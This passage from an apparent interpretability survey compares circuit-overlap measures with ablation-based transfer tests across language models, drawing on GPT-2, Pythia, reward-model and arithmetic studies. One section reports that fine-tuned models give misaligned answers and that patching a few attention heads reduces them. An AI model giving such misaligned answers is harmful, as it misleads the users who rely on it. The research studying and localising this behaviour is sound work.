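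The circuits share twice as many edges as two random sets of the same sizes would (about 46), despite the penalty, although the paper describes this overlap as close to chance. Twenty searches without the penalty also produced circuits that overlapped more than chance would predict. These circuits averaged 987 edges and together used only 6,560 different ones, so pairs of them must share at least 100 edges on average, compared with 30 by chance. Only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against a common core. The model does have many usable circuits, but some edges appear in them more often than others.

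The amount of overlap also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. With another search method, the least similar pair of name-completion circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.06 when the circuits only had to favour the correct name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's full output distribution. Some of the alternative circuits may therefore be able to do the task alone even though the intact model does not rely on them.

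So if two models' circuits overlap little, the searches may simply have found different circuits among several that would work in either model. A full ranking avoids part of this problem, since two interchangeable components can both rank highly. But redundancy can also push both of them down the list. Chen and colleagues found a path of three edges, running from the input through the first MLP layer and head L10.h07 to the output, that completes 86.7% of names correctly on its own. Removing these edges from the full model gave:

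| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

At 31%, the model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on most prompts. A ranking based on removing one edge at a time would give all three edges scores near zero.

### Shared components with different roles

High overlap may only mean that two circuits contain parts that almost every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks, ranging from addition to science questions, in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56 between different tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of individual neurons, which barely overlap between most tasks, the gap was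 29.4 points.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits: 14 MLP layers and three attention heads, one of which attends mainly to the start of the text. Two models could likewise share many top components because those components rank highly on many tasks, even if the models handle the task being studied differently. An unrelated-task baseline like Pandey's would help reveal this.

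Components can also keep similar ranks while differing in how much they affect behaviour. Each pair of Haseeb and Tahir's three fine-tuned models shares seven of its top ten heads. The researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model, then measured how often it gave misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned model | Before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
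|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top heads account for about three quarters of the misaligned answers in the financial and sports models, but only about 40% in the medical one. The overlap is the same for every pair of models, so it doesn't show this difference.

### Ablating one model by the other's ranking

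A more direct test is to check whether the components that matter in model A also matter in model B:

1. Rank the components of both models on the same task and match them.
2. Choose a behaviour to measure and an ablation method, such as replacing a component's output with its average over many prompts.
3. In model B, ablate the top component in A's ranking and record the loss of performance. Keep it ablated, add A's second component, and continue to the k-th.
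4. Restore B and repeat the process with B's own ranking, then with random rankings that have the same number of heads in each layer.
5. Average the losses over the k steps for each ranking and calculate

transfer = (L_A − L_R) / (L_B − L_R)

where L_A, L_B and L_R are the average losses in model B from A's ranking, B's ranking and the random rankings. A result of 1 means A's ranking is as good as B's own at finding the components B needs, and 0 means it is no better than chance. Swapping the models gives the result in the other direction, which may differ.

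For the five invented models, suppose each ablation costs exactly the component's score and the losses add up. Each model then plays the role of B in turn. With k = 5 and no layers to match in the random rankings, the results are:

| Model tested | Loss from its own ranking | Loss from A's ranking | Random loss | Transfer | Jaccard@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 16.8 | 8.4 | 6.75 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
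| C | 16.8 | 7.3 | 6.75 | 0.05 | 0.667 |
| D | 16.8 | 16.7 | 6.75 | 0.99 | 0.667 |
| E | 7.4 | 7.4 | 6.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Transfer separates C from D, which Jaccard cannot do. Model B's low value comes only from the order of the ablations, because following either ranking for five steps removes the same components. The final loss is therefore worth reporting as well as the average.

The experiment is worth running because real components interact, as the three edges in GPT-2 do. If losses added up, a researcher could calculate all this from the scores.

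### What transfer tests have found

Tang and colleagues report both a transfer ratio and Jaccard@10 for the heads that carry natural and substituted values in their self-reporting models. Both rankings come from the same model, so they did not need to match heads. They ablated up to 30 heads in ranked order, replacing each head's output with its average over 200 examples. They divided the area under the loss curve for the borrowed ranking by the larger of the two rankings' areas, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. The formula does not subtract a random baseline.

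The top tens overlapped more than layer-matched random sets did. The transfer ratios also showed that heads ranked for natural values transferred better to substituted values than the other way round. Jaccard gives the same result in both directions, so it could not have shown this difference.

A second study shows how far overlap and transfer can diverge. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts containing different numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answer words. They selected heads that produced this effect for one pair of words, then ablated the same heads when the model had to choose between other pairs:

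| Answer words | Jaccard with heads selected for these words | Effect removed by borrowed heads | Effect removed by newly selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 0.61 | 77% | 81% |
| A/B | 0.39 | 70% | 86% |
| cat/dog | 0.24 | 38% | 64% |

Random sets removed about 5–8%. For A/B, the borrowed heads had 82% of the effect of the newly selected ones, despite a Jaccard similarity of only 0.39. The sets could differ in size, so some of the gap between the last two columns may come from the number of heads.

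Li and colleagues also took eight heads selected on symbolic yes/no prompts and tested them on a task in ordinary language. The model read 16 short reports and answered whether more of them supported one state than another, such as a door being open or closed. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for heads selected on the ordinary-language task and 0.8 for random heads. The transfer formula gives 0.51, and their own ratio, which combines ablation with patching, is 0.555.

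They caution that this ratio compares effects and is not the fraction of heads shared. They also cannot tell whether the borrowed heads weigh the evidence or only help produce a "yes" or "no". A successful transfer test thus shows that the same components matter in both models, but those components may still do different things in each. Transplanting a component's output from one model into the other gives further evidence. Haseeb and Tahir's transplants succeeded, but they still do not conclude that the shared heads perform identical computations.

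### What the test needs and what it costs

If the two models' heads are badly matched, transfer will be low even when the models work the same way. The ablation method also matters. Setting a component's output to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. Hanna and colleagues warn that the model may therefore fail even when the component was unimportant.

For a reward model, the behaviour could be its accuracy on preference pairs or the difference in reward between the two responses. The reward scale does not matter, because all three losses come from the same model and the units cancel. But B's own ranking must be a good benchmark. A ranking based on direct contributions may not be, since these did not match patching results in the reward models Nadaf tested.

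Once the scores exist, calculating a similarity measure requires no further model runs. A transfer test with k = 10 and 20 random rankings needs 220 runs per prompt, or 44,000 for 200 prompts, in each direction. That is manageable for one pair of models. Tang and colleagues used about ten GPU-hours for all their mechanistic experiments, mostly on a model with 1 billion parameters. But testing every pair of Pythia's 154 checkpoints in both directions would take about 47 million runs for the borrowed rankings alone.

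### The case for similarity measures

Similarity measures need no behavioural test or labelled data, and they can still help predict behaviour. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words. They used attribution patching to find the top 1% of MLP units for each format, then compared each set with the one for digits:

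| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard with digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

Median accuracy with digits was 87.4%. The Italian correlation is not statistically significant, and with only 13 models even the English one is imprecise (95% interval roughly 0.34 to 0.92). Still, models whose circuits overlapped more tended to be better at sums written in words.

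For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the units in the digit circuit. The model almost always answered wrongly when the total was low, while a high total made a correct answer more likely but far from certain. The total therefore predicts failure better than success, and it does not show what the units compute.

These results support using a similarity measure to decide where to run a transfer test. For Pythia, a researcher could compare all 11,781 pairs of checkpoints, then test the 20 pairs with the most unexpected drops in similarity. With k = 10 and 200 prompts, testing the borrowed rankings would take 80,000 runs, instead of 47 million for all the pairs. The tests should also include some pairs with high similarity, since instruction tuning changed some models' behaviour a great deal but left most of their top heads in place.
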